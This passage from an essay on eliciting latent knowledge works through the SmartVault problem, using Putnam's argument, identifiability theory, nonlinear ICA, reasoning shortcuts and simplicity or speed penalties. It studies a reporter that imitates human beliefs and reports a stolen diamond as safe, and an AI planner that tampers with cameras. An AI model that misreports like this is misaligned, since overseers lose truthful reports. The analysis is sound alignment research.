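The comparison with Putnam is inexact. He considers one world and asks which interpretations make a body of sentences true of it, whereas a reporter's labels come from many latent states, and the reporter has to answer the same question in all of them. c.trout mentions this difference in a footnote and expects it not to affect the argument, but it matters a lot for a dictionary that stays the same across states.

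Suppose a dictionary maps "the diamond is there" to whether the lights are on. If the owner has labeled only one state, in which the diamond is there and the lights are on, the dictionary fits. It fails as soon as she labels a state in which the diamond is there and the lights are off. Suppose the predictor has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features like this one, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of matching any given label. After $n$ labels, the expected number that match every label is $1000/2^n$, which is about one after 10 labels and about 0.001 after 20. Labeled data would probably rule out most scrambled dictionaries of the diamond-and-eggs kind quickly.

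This calculation does not apply to a feature that matches every label for a reason other than chance. In both labeled states of the four-state vault, the camera image matches the diamond's actual location, so more labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two.

A dictionary can also stay consistent with the labels by changing from state to state, as Putnam's reading of "cat" does. If it can use any feature in each state, it can fit any set of labels, and the candidates again include every possible function. The size of this threat depends on how freely a trainable reporter can vary its dictionary. Putnam's argument has no bearing on that, because he places no limit on how complicated an interpretation may be.

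A full permutation of the kind Putnam describes is consistent with every label, even correct labels for the tampered states, because it changes no truth values. This also makes it harmless, because a translator that used the permuted dictionary would give the same answers as the direct translator in every state. Since a translator is defined as a function, the two are the same translator. The owner needs to worry only about reinterpretations that preserve the labeled answers and change some of the others.

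### Natural properties, charity and causes

Some philosophers have tried to rule out unwanted interpretations by adding a condition that is independent of how well an interpretation fits what people say. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis proposed that some properties are objectively more natural than others and therefore easier to refer to. For example, having a certain mass might be perfectly natural, while being a cat in some circumstances and a cherry in others is not. On his view, the right interpretation best balances making people's total theory true against giving their words natural referents. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Lewis measures how natural a property is by the length of its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. Lewis credited the idea to Gary Merrill, who recommended it to Putnam's opponents without endorsing it, according to the University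 of Manchester's *Letter of the Month, September 2018* (2018).

Lewis's proposal depends on a substantial claim about the world. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, an article with the same main title as Lewis's, points out that Lewis has to treat classes as real and as divided into natural and arbitrary ones. Williams (2005) defends the proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc, but argues that it has severe limitations.

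For a reporter, there is the further problem of whose terms the definitions should use. Lewis could appeal to physics, but a developer has to work with the predictor's variables. If the most basic of these describe pixels, "the camera shows a diamond" may have a shorter definition than "a diamond is on the pedestal", and a preference for short definitions would then favor the wrong reading. A training program also cannot look up which properties are natural, so it would need a stand-in such as simplicity.

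Donald Davidson relied on a principle of charity, by which an interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right. She needs an assumption like this because she has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. If someone says "It's raining" on a dry day, he may have a false belief or may be using the words differently. Charity rules out readings that make most of what people say false. Permutations pass this test because they don't change which sentences are true, and Davidson was content with that. He compared choosing among the remaining readings to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which record the same temperatures in different numbers.

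Charity is less helpful when the interpreter knows less than the system she is interpreting. If the owner extends it to the teacher, it favors readings that make the teacher's answers true, which is the tendency c.trout warns about. If she extends it to the predictor, she has to judge what is right by her own beliefs, and during a hidden theft she believes the diamond is safe, so the most charitable reading has the predictor agree with her. Davidson allows for mistakes that an interpreter can explain, and a fake picture would explain her mistake, but she would first have to know the picture was fake.

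On causal theories, a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection to its use. Kripke and Putnam both defended accounts in which someone first attaches a name to a thing and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Putnam later stressed that these accounts assume people can already single out the thing they are naming. He also discussed a version in which a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it, and remarked that the dominant source of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks. Similarly, when a person labels a case in the vault example "yes", the diamond and its image on her screen are both causes of her answer. Saying only that "diamond" refers to a cause of the label doesn't settle which cause it refers to.

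c.trout suggests making use of history in a different way. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because people gave the planet that name in 1846 and others passed it on. Developers could likewise interpret a predictor while it is training and record when each new feature appears. If they know that the next batch of data is about cats, they can watch for a feature that detects cats and then keep track of it. This would give them evidence that a finished network might not provide. It would also take a lot of work, and somebody would still have to decide whether the new feature represents cats or only pictures of cats.

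### When a constraint is "just more theory"

Putnam had a general answer to anyone who added a condition on reference. Adding a causal theory of reference to our other beliefs, he wrote, is "just adding more theory". The word "causes" needs an interpretation too. If we permute its interpretation along with those of all other words, the sentence "Words refer to what causes their use" remains true while every reference changes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, Putnam had earlier treated causality as an anchor between language and reality, but now treated it as just another relation.

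PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* notes that much of the later debate concerns whether this answer is legitimate. Lewis thought it was not. He held that an interpretation must actually assign natural referents, and that making the sentence "Our words have natural referents" true is not enough. Putnam could ask in reply what makes Lewis's word "natural" pick out one division of properties instead of another.

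For a reporter, stating a condition differs in practice from imposing it. Suppose the owner adds the question "Are you telling me about the diamond itself, and not just the footage?" and labels "yes" as the right answer. The human simulator can pass by predicting that answer, without changing what it says about the hidden theft. Putnam's retort applies here because the owner has only added another sentence for the reporter to fit.

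Now suppose that a developer adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(f) = \text{error of } f \text{ on the labels} + \lambda R(f).$$

Here $R(f)$ is some measurable property of the reporter $f$, such as its size or the number of steps it takes, and $\lambda$ sets how much that property counts. A program calculates $R(f)$ from the reporter's parameters or operation, so giving the word "size" a new meaning doesn't lower the penalty. Any description can be reinterpreted, including the developer's description of the program, but the program would still calculate the same number. Putnam's retort therefore doesn't apply to this kind of constraint.

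It does apply, in a modified form, to c.trout's main proposal, which is to train the reporter on the judgments of experts in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks compute their outputs). The experts would examine a chosen part of the predictor and say what it represents, and the reporter would learn to give the same answers. This training encourages the reporter to use the predictor's structure. But the experts' judgments are also labels, and c.trout accepts that the reporter would copy their systematic mistakes.

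A developer who builds a constraint into training still needs a separate argument that the property she measures favors the direct translator. A program can calculate a reporter's size or running time, but it can't directly calculate whether the reporter's answers are about the diamond. In the four-state vault, for example, a penalty for each variable a reporter reads might not favor the direct translator. The direct translator reads only $d$, whether the diamond is there, and it has a smaller penalty than a reporter that computes "$d$ or $t$" by also reading $t$, whether someone has tampered with the camera. But the predictor has to forecast the footage, so it may already store what the camera will show as a single variable. The human simulator could then read only that variable, and the two reporters would have the same penalty as well as the same labels.

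## Identifiability: when data and assumptions leave one translator

A condition added to training succeeds if it removes the wrong translators and keeps the right one. Statisticians call something identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possibility for it. Let $A$ be the set of translators that meet the added assumptions. The remaining candidates are those in both $F_D$ and $A$, and the direct translator is identifiable if it is the only one.

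The usual definition concerns a statistical model whose parameters $\theta$ assign probabilities $p_\theta$ to the data. The parameters are identifiable if two different settings never give the same probabilities, because even unlimited data could not tell such settings apart. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, use a looser version. Parameters are identifiable up to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if

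$$p_\theta = p_{\tilde\theta} \implies \theta \sim \tilde\theta.$$

Unlimited data then narrow the possibilities to one class of equivalent settings. How much this helps depends on what the class contains. If a method finds the right yes-or-no fact but might have it backwards, one correct label shows which answer is which. But if the method might confuse the diamond with the image of a diamond on the screen, labels from untampered cases won't help, because the two always match in those cases.

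Partial identification is weaker still, but it lets the owner rely on any answer that all the remaining translators share.

### Answering only where the candidates agree

A cautious reporter could answer when all the remaining translators agree and otherwise output "I don't know". *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learning algorithms that work this way. One of them keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the data so far. If all of these hypotheses give the same answer for a new case, the algorithm outputs that answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the true answer, and removes every hypothesis that got the case wrong. This removes at least one hypothesis each time, so an algorithm that starts with $N$ hypotheses outputs "I don't know" at most $N-1$ times.

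In one example, a regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular is there to keep the peace. With ten regulars, there are 90 hypotheses about who these two are, so the algorithm outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times. An algorithm that simply memorized the outcome for each group of customers might need the outcome for all 1,024 groups.

In another example, the algorithm can deduce a cost that is missing from its training data. The cost of each road in a network is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. A road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3, and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2 under any weights that fit those two costs, because its features are the difference between those of the other two roads. The cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1) remains unknown.

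The deduction works only because the cost must be a weighted sum. If it could be any function of the features, the road with features (0, 1, 1) could cost anything. Likewise, if $F$ contains every function from the translator's inputs to its outputs, every unlabeled case has a dissenter, and a cautious reporter can only repeat the labels.

The reporter can do better when the class of translators is restricted. For example, if translators in the four-state vault cannot compute "not", only $d$ and "$d$ or $t$" remain. Both answer yes when the diamond is there and someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter can answer yes too. They disagree about the hidden theft, so the reporter answers "I don't know". An owner who rejects every plan that gets this response would never lose the diamond to a theft hidden by a fake picture, even though the labels have not identified the direct translator.

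This safety depends on having the direct translator in the class. If the human simulator were the only member that fit the labels, the reporter would detect no disagreement and would say that the stolen diamond was safe. Li and colleagues likewise assume that the true hypothesis is on the list at the start, and that the learner receives the true answer whenever it abstains. The vault's owner can't provide this answer for the tampered cases, so her list never gets shorter and the reporter keeps refusing the same questions. If most useful plans involve something people can't judge, it might refuse nearly all of them.

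### An assumption about the diamond and the camera

The owner could also add an assumption about the world. Suppose that whether the diamond is there is statistically independent of whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The right translator should then say yes equally often with and without tampering. All four translators that fit the labels agree when there is no tampering, and say yes with probability $P(d)$. They differ when there is tampering:

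| Translator | "Yes" given tampering | If $P(d) = 1/2$ | If $P(d) = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | $P(d)$ | 50% | 90% |
| $d$ or $t$ | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| $d$ and not $t$ | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| exactly one of $d$ and $t$ | $1 - P(d)$ | 50% | 10% |

If $P(d) = 0.9$, a translator must output yes in 90% of tampered cases. Only $d$ does, so the owner has identified the direct translator without labeling any tampered cases. But if $P(d) = 1/2$, the translator "exactly one of $d$ and $t$" also passes, although it is wrong in every tampered case.

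The difference comes from symmetry. When "diamond there" and "diamond gone" are equally likely, exchanging them in all the tampered cases changes no label and no probability that the owner can use, so she cannot tell which way round is right. When $P(d) = 0.9$, the exchange turns 90% into 10%, which she can detect. In general, identification fails if some rearrangement of the possibilities changes the answers but leaves the data and all the assumptions unchanged. Near-symmetry is also a problem in practice. With $P(d) = 0.51$, the two rates would be 51% and 49%, and the owner would need about 10,000 tampered cases for this gap to be four times the standard error.

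A false assumption can be worse than none because it can rule out the direct translator. Thieves tamper with cameras to steal, so the diamond is probably missing more often when there is tampering. Suppose it is there in 90% of untampered cases but only 10% of tampered ones. The direct translator then answers yes at those two rates and fails the independence test. The translator that answers yes when exactly one of $d$ and $t$ is true does so 90% of the time in both groups. It is the only candidate that passes, and the owner would have no labels to reveal the error.

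The test also requires her to sort cases by whether there was tampering, so she must already have located $t$ in the latent state. But finding $t$ is the same kind of problem as finding $d$, and an owner who had found $t$ could simply reject every plan that involves tampering.

She might try to find both facts at once by looking for any two independent yes-or-no facts that together distinguish the four states. There are 24 ways to describe the four states with two yes-or-no facts. If $P(d) = 0.9$, $P(t) = 0.01$ and $d$ and $t$ are independent, only eight of these use independent facts, and those eight only swap or negate $d$ and $t$. The labels then rule out everything except $d$. This works because somebody has already reduced the latent state to four possibilities. A real predictor's latent state can have thousands of continuous variables, and the search for independent factors is then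 much less successful.

### Looking for independent factors

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the standard method for such a search. It assumes that an unknown function $f$ has mixed independent factors $z$ into the observations, $x = f(z)$, and it tries to recover the factors from $x$ alone. This can fail even when $f$ is linear, because of symmetry. If two independent factors follow the same Gaussian distribution (bell curve), their values form a round cloud. The coordinates along any two perpendicular axes through the cloud's center are then also independent, so the data cannot show which pair of axes matches the original factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that non-Gaussian factors remove this ambiguity in the linear case.

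If $f$ can be nonlinear, the shape of the distributions no longer helps. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than trivial ways. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as one of the independent factors.

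To see why, take people's heights and weights, which are related. Replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers together still determine the weight. Height is therefore an acceptable factor. But we could equally have started with weight and used height percentiles, so we can't use independence to choose between the two pairs. In the vault, the brightness of the part of the screen where the diamond appears would also be an acceptable factor, so this method could easily give the owner a variable about the footage.

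Research on disentangled representations, in which each coordinate tracks one underlying factor, ran into the same difficulty. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proved that such representations cannot be learned without supervision for arbitrary models with two or more independent factors. For any such model, infinitely many others give the observations exactly the same distribution but have different factors. One can construct an example by transforming each factor to follow the same bell curve, rotating the resulting round cloud of points, and reversing the transformation. Each new factor depends on several of the old ones, so a representation that separates the old factors mixes up the new ones.

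*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that unlimited data would not help, and that learners need some form of supervision or inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions). It also notes that the theorem doesn't account for structure that real data may have, so a model might still find the right factors in practice. Although the vault's owner has labels and the theorem assumes none, it shows that she can't expect the statistics of unlabeled footage to settle the cases her labels leave open.

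### Using something that changes the factors

A change in circumstances can break the symmetry. Suppose that two independent factors each have variance 1 on weekdays, but the first has variance 4 at weekends. Factors rotated by 45 degrees fit the weekday data equally well. At weekends, however, the rotated factors have a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so they are no longer independent, and anyone who knows which data come from weekdays and which from weekends can rule them out.

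Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, develop this idea for nonlinear mixing and for the kind of autoencoder that serves as the SmartVault's predictor. They assume that the factors are independent given an additional observed variable $u$, and that $u$ affects the observations only through the factors. If the distributions of the factors change enough as $u$ changes, the factors can be recovered up to simple transformations. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) summarizes this work and gives class labels and earlier time steps as examples of $u$.

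The vault's owner has many candidates for $u$, such as the hour or which guards are on duty. But the theorem also requires the diamond's presence and the tampering to be independent for each value of $u$. That is no more believable than the original independence assumption, because a thief tampers with the camera in order to steal the diamond, whatever the hour and whoever is on duty.

Interventions can play the same role as $u$. An experimenter who changes one factor and leaves the others alone produces a second set of data, in which the wrong factors may no longer look independent. The owner could have a guard remove the diamond at random times, which would make its absence independent of any tampering she also arranged at random. But such experiments, like an operator's labels, cover only the kinds of tampering that people know how to arrange.

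### When two predictors have the same representation

Some theorems get closer to current AI systems because they start with a trained network's own representation and do not assume independent factors. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It turns the preceding text $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, called an embedding, and has another list $g(y)$ for each token $y$. The probability of $y$ depends on the dot product of the two lists:

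$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big).$$

Two models can give the same probabilities with different embeddings. For example, doubling every number in $f(x)$ and halving every number in $g(y)$ leaves the dot product unchanged. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for a large family of models, if two models give the same probabilities everywhere and their embeddings $f(x)$ and $\tilde f(x)$ have the same length, then $f(x) = M\tilde f(x)$ for some invertible matrix $M$. This requires the embeddings and the token lists $g(y)$ to vary in every direction of the space. The result holds exactly only with unlimited data and computing power, but in their experiments, representations came closer to this linear relationship with larger models and more data.

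Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues drop the requirements that the embeddings have the same number of dimensions and vary in every direction. The matrix then relates only the parts of the embeddings that affect the dot product, and the rest can differ in any way. They conclude that certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none. One such property is that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, can recover the answer to a question such as "Is the text written in English?"

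This helps a researcher judge whether a finding about one predictor will carry over to an equivalent one, but it does not determine which translator is right for a given predictor. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding represents $d$ and another represents whether the camera shows a diamond. A probe on either coordinate fits the owner's labels. In an equivalent predictor, $M$ may mix the coordinates, but one weighted sum still gives $d$ and another still gives whether the camera shows a diamond, so both translators remain possible.

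The probe in this theorem recovers only the probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no" if the question came directly after the text. For a model that predicts what people write, these would be the probabilities of a person's answer. After the hidden theft, a person who had seen only the footage would write "yes".

Both theorems assume that the two models give exactly the same probabilities, but separately trained models do so only approximately. *All or None* also discusses a regularity that its theorem does not guarantee. Pairs such as "easy" and "easiest" or "lucky" and "luckiest" often differ in parallel directions, even in plots that include parts of the representation that equivalent models can distort. Something besides matching the data, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, therefore seems to influence which of the equivalent models training produces.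 A similar influence could favor one translator over another, but the theorem does not show which translator it would favor.

### Counting the wrong concepts

Research on neuro-symbolic models comes closest to the reporter problem. In these models, a neural network predicts concepts from an image, and fixed logical rules derive a label from those concepts. Training usually supervises only the label. A reasoning shortcut is an incorrect mapping from images to concepts that still produces the right labels.

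*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights makes the car stop whenever it should, so no amount of training data on stopping will reveal the error. If someone reuses the network's concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for pedestrians.

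They also give a formula for the number of readings that fit. It assumes that each image determines the true concepts $g$ and that the rules, written as a function $\beta$, determine one label for each set of concepts. If $\alpha$ is a map from true concepts to the concepts the network reports, the number of maps that fit is

$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}.$$

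In their review *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) count the maps that fit the labels when the input is two bits and the label is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. Two of the four pairs of bits have label 0 and two have label 1. A map can send each pair to either pair with the same label, so $2^4 = 16$ maps fit even if the training data include every pair. One of these maps is correct, and the other 15 are wrong maps called shortcuts.

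If the network has to read each bit separately and in the same way, only two maps fit the labels, the correct one and one that flips both bits. The flipped map fits because flipping both bits never changes whether exactly one of them is 1. If the label is the sum of the bits instead, the flip turns a sum of 0 into 2, so only the correct map fits. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura and colleagues (2026) trace shortcuts in general to such symmetries in the rules. Ruling out shortcuts requires checking that no two concept values can be swapped, but that check isn't sufficient.

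The same count applies to the vault. Suppose the reporter must give values for both $d$ and $t$, and the owner checks that they are consistent with the footage, given that the camera shows a diamond exactly when $d$ or $t$ holds. When the screen shows no diamond, the only acceptable report is that both are false. Three of the four states put a diamond on the screen, and each of these has three acceptable reports, so $3^3 = 27$ maps fit. Correct labels for both facts in the untampered states reduce this to nine. In each tampered state, some of the nine maps give the report that the diamond is there and others that it is gone. They also differ on $t$, so knowing how the camera works does not determine either fact in the states without labels.

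More varied tasks can help. In the 2023 experiments, some networks had to learn handwritten digits from a few examples of sums and products. On a standard measure of concept accuracy, one method scored 0 out of 100 when trained on sums alone, 37.6 when trained on products alone, and 99.8 when trained on both. For the vault, the equivalent would be to find more rules that connect the diamond to things the owner can check, and that would fail if a reporter's answer about the tampered cases were wrong.

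Marconato, Vergari and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts appear when the rules merely allow them. They trained networks to add two handwritten digits, with every combination of digits in the training data. For each of three ways of combining networks with rules, they collected 30 nearly perfect models. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7%, 82.9% and 100% of the models for the three methods. When they made the network read each digit separately, none of the models had a shortcut.

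That remedy relied on knowing which part of the input contained each digit, and it stopped working when the data covered fewer combinations. With only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits in training, one method that read each digit separately scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. On real driving scenes, a model scored 71.4 on what the car should do but 39.4 on the concepts behind the decision. Labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

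These models show that wrong concepts can be common in training, not just possible in theory. But they were trained without labels for the concepts themselves, whereas a reporter gets direct labels for the diamond in many ordinary cases. We therefore can't infer how often a reporter would go wrong from how often these models learn wrong concepts.

The 2025 review also describes methods that combine several shortcuts into one model and use their disagreements to show which concepts are unreliable. These methods are a practical version of the cautious reporter, but they can detect a disagreement only if training has found translators that give different answers. If all the reporters had become human simulators, they would all report that the stolen diamond was safe.

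### Which assumptions the owner could check

Each of these results depends on assumptions that may or may not hold for a predictor and the people who question it:

| Assumption | Could it hold? | Could the owner check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The latent state determines the right answer | Yes, for facts the predictor needs in order to forecast well | Only in cases people can label |
| People's rules correctly connect the facts to the footage | Yes, for familiar kinds of tampering | Not for unfamiliar kinds |
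| The diamond's presence is independent of tampering | Probably not | Only after locating both in the latent state |
| The factors are independent given the hour or some other observed variable | Probably not | Only after locating the factors |
| Two predictors give the same probabilities | Approximately | Approximately, by comparing their forecasts |
| The direct translator belongs to a restricted class | Perhaps, if the class is large enough | Not in cases people can't label |

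She could get some evidence about an assumption by withholding labels she already has. For example, she could leave clumsy tampering out of the training data, apply the assumption, and see whether the translator it selects gets those cases right. A failure would be a good reason to drop the assumption, but she would learn less from a success, because clumsy tampering might satisfy an assumption that a more sophisticated attack violates.

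Another weakness of assumptions about how often things happen is that the frequencies depend on who runs the vault. If a person tampers with the camera at random during training, the diamond's presence is independent of tampering. Once an AI system chooses the plans, its search favors those whose predicted footage looks good, so it may tamper mainly when the diamond is gone. The owner's test could then fail in use even though it was valid for the training data.

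A restriction on the class of translators doesn't have this weakness, since changing who runs the vault doesn't change which functions a reporter can compute. But to identify the direct translator this way, a developer would need a class that includes it and excludes every human simulator that fits the labels. She can't confirm that a class meets both conditions by looking at answers to the tampered cases, so she would need a separate argument, as she would for a penalty on size or running time.

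## Choosing by simplicity or speed

A penalty on a reporter's size or running time gives training a way to break ties. In the loss $L(f) = \text{error} + \lambda R(f)$, suppose the direct translator $f_D$ and the human simulator $f_H$ make the same errors on the labels. Then

$$L(f_D) - L(f_H) = \lambda\,\big(R(f_D) - R(f_H)\big).$$

If all the labels are correct, the reporter with the smaller penalty has the lower loss, however small $\lambda$ is. If some labels are wrong, a tiny $\lambda$ is no longer enough. For example, if the simulator's error is 0.001 lower because it copies people's mistakes, the direct translator has the lower loss only if $\lambda$ times its penalty is more than 0.001 below $\lambda$ times the simulator's.

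This kind of penalty can also leave the owner worse off than using no penalty. If the human simulator is the smaller or faster reporter, the penalty selects it.

### Penalizing length

The case for a complexity penalty starts from what each reporter has to contain. The human simulator needs the whole human Bayes net, including how its variables depend on one another, and a procedure for inference. The direct translator needs only a function $c_i$ for each human variable $i$, which computes that variable from the predictor's variables. Writing $\ell$ for the length of a description, the penalty favors the direct translator if

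$$\sum_i \ell(c_i) \;<\; \ell(\text{human net}) + \ell(\text{inference}) + \ell(\text{extracting the footage}).$$

Christiano and colleagues suggest making this condition easier to satisfy by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The direct translator then needs only one or a few functions, while the simulator stays about the same size because it needs most of the human net to answer even one question well. If the human net takes 200,000 bits to describe and each of its 1,000 variables takes 100 bits to locate in the predictor, a general direct translator takes 100,000 bits and one for a single question takes only 100.

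Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a predictor with a much bigger net. The right side depends only on people, so it stays fixed, but $\ell(c_i)$ can grow with the predictor. If locating the diamond takes 300,000 bits instead of 100, the simulator is shorter even for that one question. In their example, the predictor reasons about low-level physics and the question is how many people are in a room. The translating function might get longer with each layer between the two models, from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields. They admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex, but they expect other mismatches between concepts to have a similar effect.

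Christiano later said that the direct translator probably can't be arbitrarily complex compared with the predictor. He expects its complexity to be at most that of the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the human model. This would keep training both together practical, but it wouldn't make the direct translator shorter than the simulator. If the predictor takes a trillion bits to describe, a translator with 0.1% of its complexity still takes a billion.

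An argument credited to the machine-learning researcher Collin Burns suggests that the direct translator's description could be much shorter. A fairly short list of right answers to questions that people can't answer yet, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, might be enough to distinguish what the predictor represents as true from what it represents people as believing. The list would then specify the direct translator in few bits, even though nobody knows what the bits are. But turning the list into a working reporter would take a search through possible translators, so a short description of this kind doesn't imply a small network that answers quickly.

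The simulator's length is uncertain too. If the predictor already contains a detailed model of people, the reporter needs only a short instruction to use it. Otherwise the reporter has to learn how people reason, which could take a long description. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one example of a reporter that learns to reason on its own instead of looking at the predictor. It predicts that such a reporter's abilities won't generalize to questions harder than those it trained on.

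### Still life, soup and large patterns

The Game of Life shows that a predictor can be enormous without being complicated, since a few short rules govern every cell. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives specific sizes for an earlier version of the example that Christiano and colleagues used. The predictor represents every cell, while people see a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of numbers, each the count of live cells in a block of $10^7$ by $10^7$ cells. They get a new frame every $10^8$ steps. They explain the counts using stable patterns called still life, churning regions called soup, and gliders, which are small objects that travel diagonally. A glider moves one cell every four steps, so it crosses 2.5 blocks between frames.

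Suppose the question is whether a block contains still life or soup. A direct translator can apply the rules to the block once and check whether any cell changes. Its program is a few lines long for a block of any size, but it has to examine $10^{14}$ cells. The human simulator needs a longer program, with rules for how soup spreads, shrinks, settles down and produces gliders. But it starts from the counts, which the predictor has already computed to make its forecast. If it uses 100 frames of a million counts each and spends 1,000 steps on each count, it takes $10^{11}$ steps and is about a thousand times faster. A penalty on length would therefore favor the direct translator, and a penalty on time would favor the human simulator.

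The choice matters if some soup can regulate its own cell count so that it looks like still life. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, people protect a glider with thick walls of still life. Something like nanotechnology turns part of a wall into this kind of soup and gets through to the glider. The direct translator reports soup, while the human simulator reports that the wall is intact.

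Length can favor the human simulator as well if the question is about a particular large pattern. A glider has four directions and four stages of movement, so the direct translator can recognize one from 16 arrangements of nine cells, which take 144 bits to list. A pattern that fills a square with sides of $k$ cells and has no shorter description takes $k^2$ bits:

| Cost | Direct translator | Human simulator |
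|---|---|---|
| Describing the pattern | Up to $k^2$ bits | Nothing extra, if people's rules stay the same |
| Describing how people reason | Nothing | Fixed |
| Reading the predictor | Up to $k^2$ cells for each place checked | A fixed number of counts |
| Inference | Reuses the predictor's | Fixed |

If the human model takes a million bits, the simulator becomes shorter than the direct translator once $k$ passes about 1,000. The direct translator can still be shorter for much larger patterns if they have a short description. For example, "nothing changes" describes a still life of any size. Whether a length penalty works therefore depends on how briefly the thing people ask about can be defined in the predictor's terms, and whether a time penalty works depends on how much of the predictor the reporter has to read.

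### Penalizing computation time

In the four-state vault, the direct translator reads one variable, while a human simulator that works from the footage has to do inference in the human net even to answer a simple question. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider setting the penalty $R(f)$ to the number of steps the reporter takes. A very large predictor is again a problem. If it has $10^{13}$ variables, the direct translator may have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question, even if each takes very little work. A simulator with a fixed running time would then be faster.

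But the simulator may not have a fixed running time. Exact inference in a realistic human model is out of reach, since the world contains problems like working out the plain text of an encrypted message. A simulator can only do its best, and its answers get better as it spends more time. The predictor has already done its own inference, and the direct translator can use the results without paying for them again. As predictors grow, there may be more of this work to reuse. With some invented numbers:

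| Reporter | Steps | Error on the labels | Loss if $\lambda = 10^{-10}$ | Loss if $\lambda = 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick human simulator | $10^6$ | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| Thorough human simulator | $10^9$ | 0.0001 | 0.1001 | 10.0001 |
| Direct translator | $10^7$ | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.1001 |

With the weaker penalty, the direct translator has the lowest loss. The quick simulator gets too many labels wrong, and the thorough one takes too long. With the stronger penalty, the quick simulator has the lowest loss despite its mistakes.

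The direct translator's advantage disappears if the labeled cases are too easy. If the quick simulator also had an error of 0.0001, it would have the lowest loss for any positive $\lambda$. So the labeled cases must include questions that take a lot of inference to answer from the footage. A question about an encrypted message wouldn't help, because the predictor probably couldn't decrypt it either, and the direct translator would have no answer to report. The questions need answers that the predictor has already computed, that people can label correctly, and that a simulator can't find quickly. Labelers could supply some of these answers after seeing later footage.

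Even then, the direct translator has to be faster or simpler than other alternatives to the simulator. A simulator might use a few intermediate results from the predictor to speed up its hardest inferences and still answer according to what people would believe. Training could select this hybrid if it saved more time, or added less to the reporter's length, than switching to direct translation.

Christiano and colleagues consider a time penalty more promising than a complexity penalty because they can't rule out a clever data set that would make the time penalty work. They thought it might work even better combined with checks on the reporter's consistency, and they also considered penalizing the reporter for the computation used to produce each variable it reads. The Alignment Research Center relied on the same comparison of simplicity and speed when it reviewed contest entries. Its counterexample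 to rewarding varied answers applies when the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator.

### Making the direct translator "pay for itself"

In 2021, before the SmartVault report, Christiano tried to remove one advantage the human simulator might have. If a single model has to describe the world, including people, and answer questions, its description of people already covers how they use language, because it has to predict what they say. The human simulator can take its answers from these predictions. The direct translator needs a separate account of what words mean, so the model has to specify language twice.

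In Christiano's illustrative example, the world model takes $N$ bits, where $N$ is a trillion. The part that answers honestly, which he calls the intended head, takes another 10,000 bits, and the part that imitates people takes another 1,000. A preference for short descriptions then selects the imitator, because its total is $N + 1{,}000$ bits rather than $N + 10{,}000$.

He proposes a model with both heads and fills in its parameters in two stages. The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving the people in it mostly unspecified. The second stage fills in the rest, but keeps only completions for which the two heads agree on the training questions. If a random completion passes this test with probability $p$, the condition saves $-\log_2 p$ bits, since the description no longer has to distinguish the right completion from all those that fail. The total is

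$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} + \log_2 p\right).$$

Most random completions would produce people who talk nonsense. Christiano supposes that a random choice of people is about as likely to give correct language as a random choice of head is to give the intended one, which makes $p = 2^{-10{,}000}$. The total is then $N + 1{,}000$ bits, the same as for the imitator alone, because the intended head constrains the model of people enough to save as many bits as the head takes to specify.

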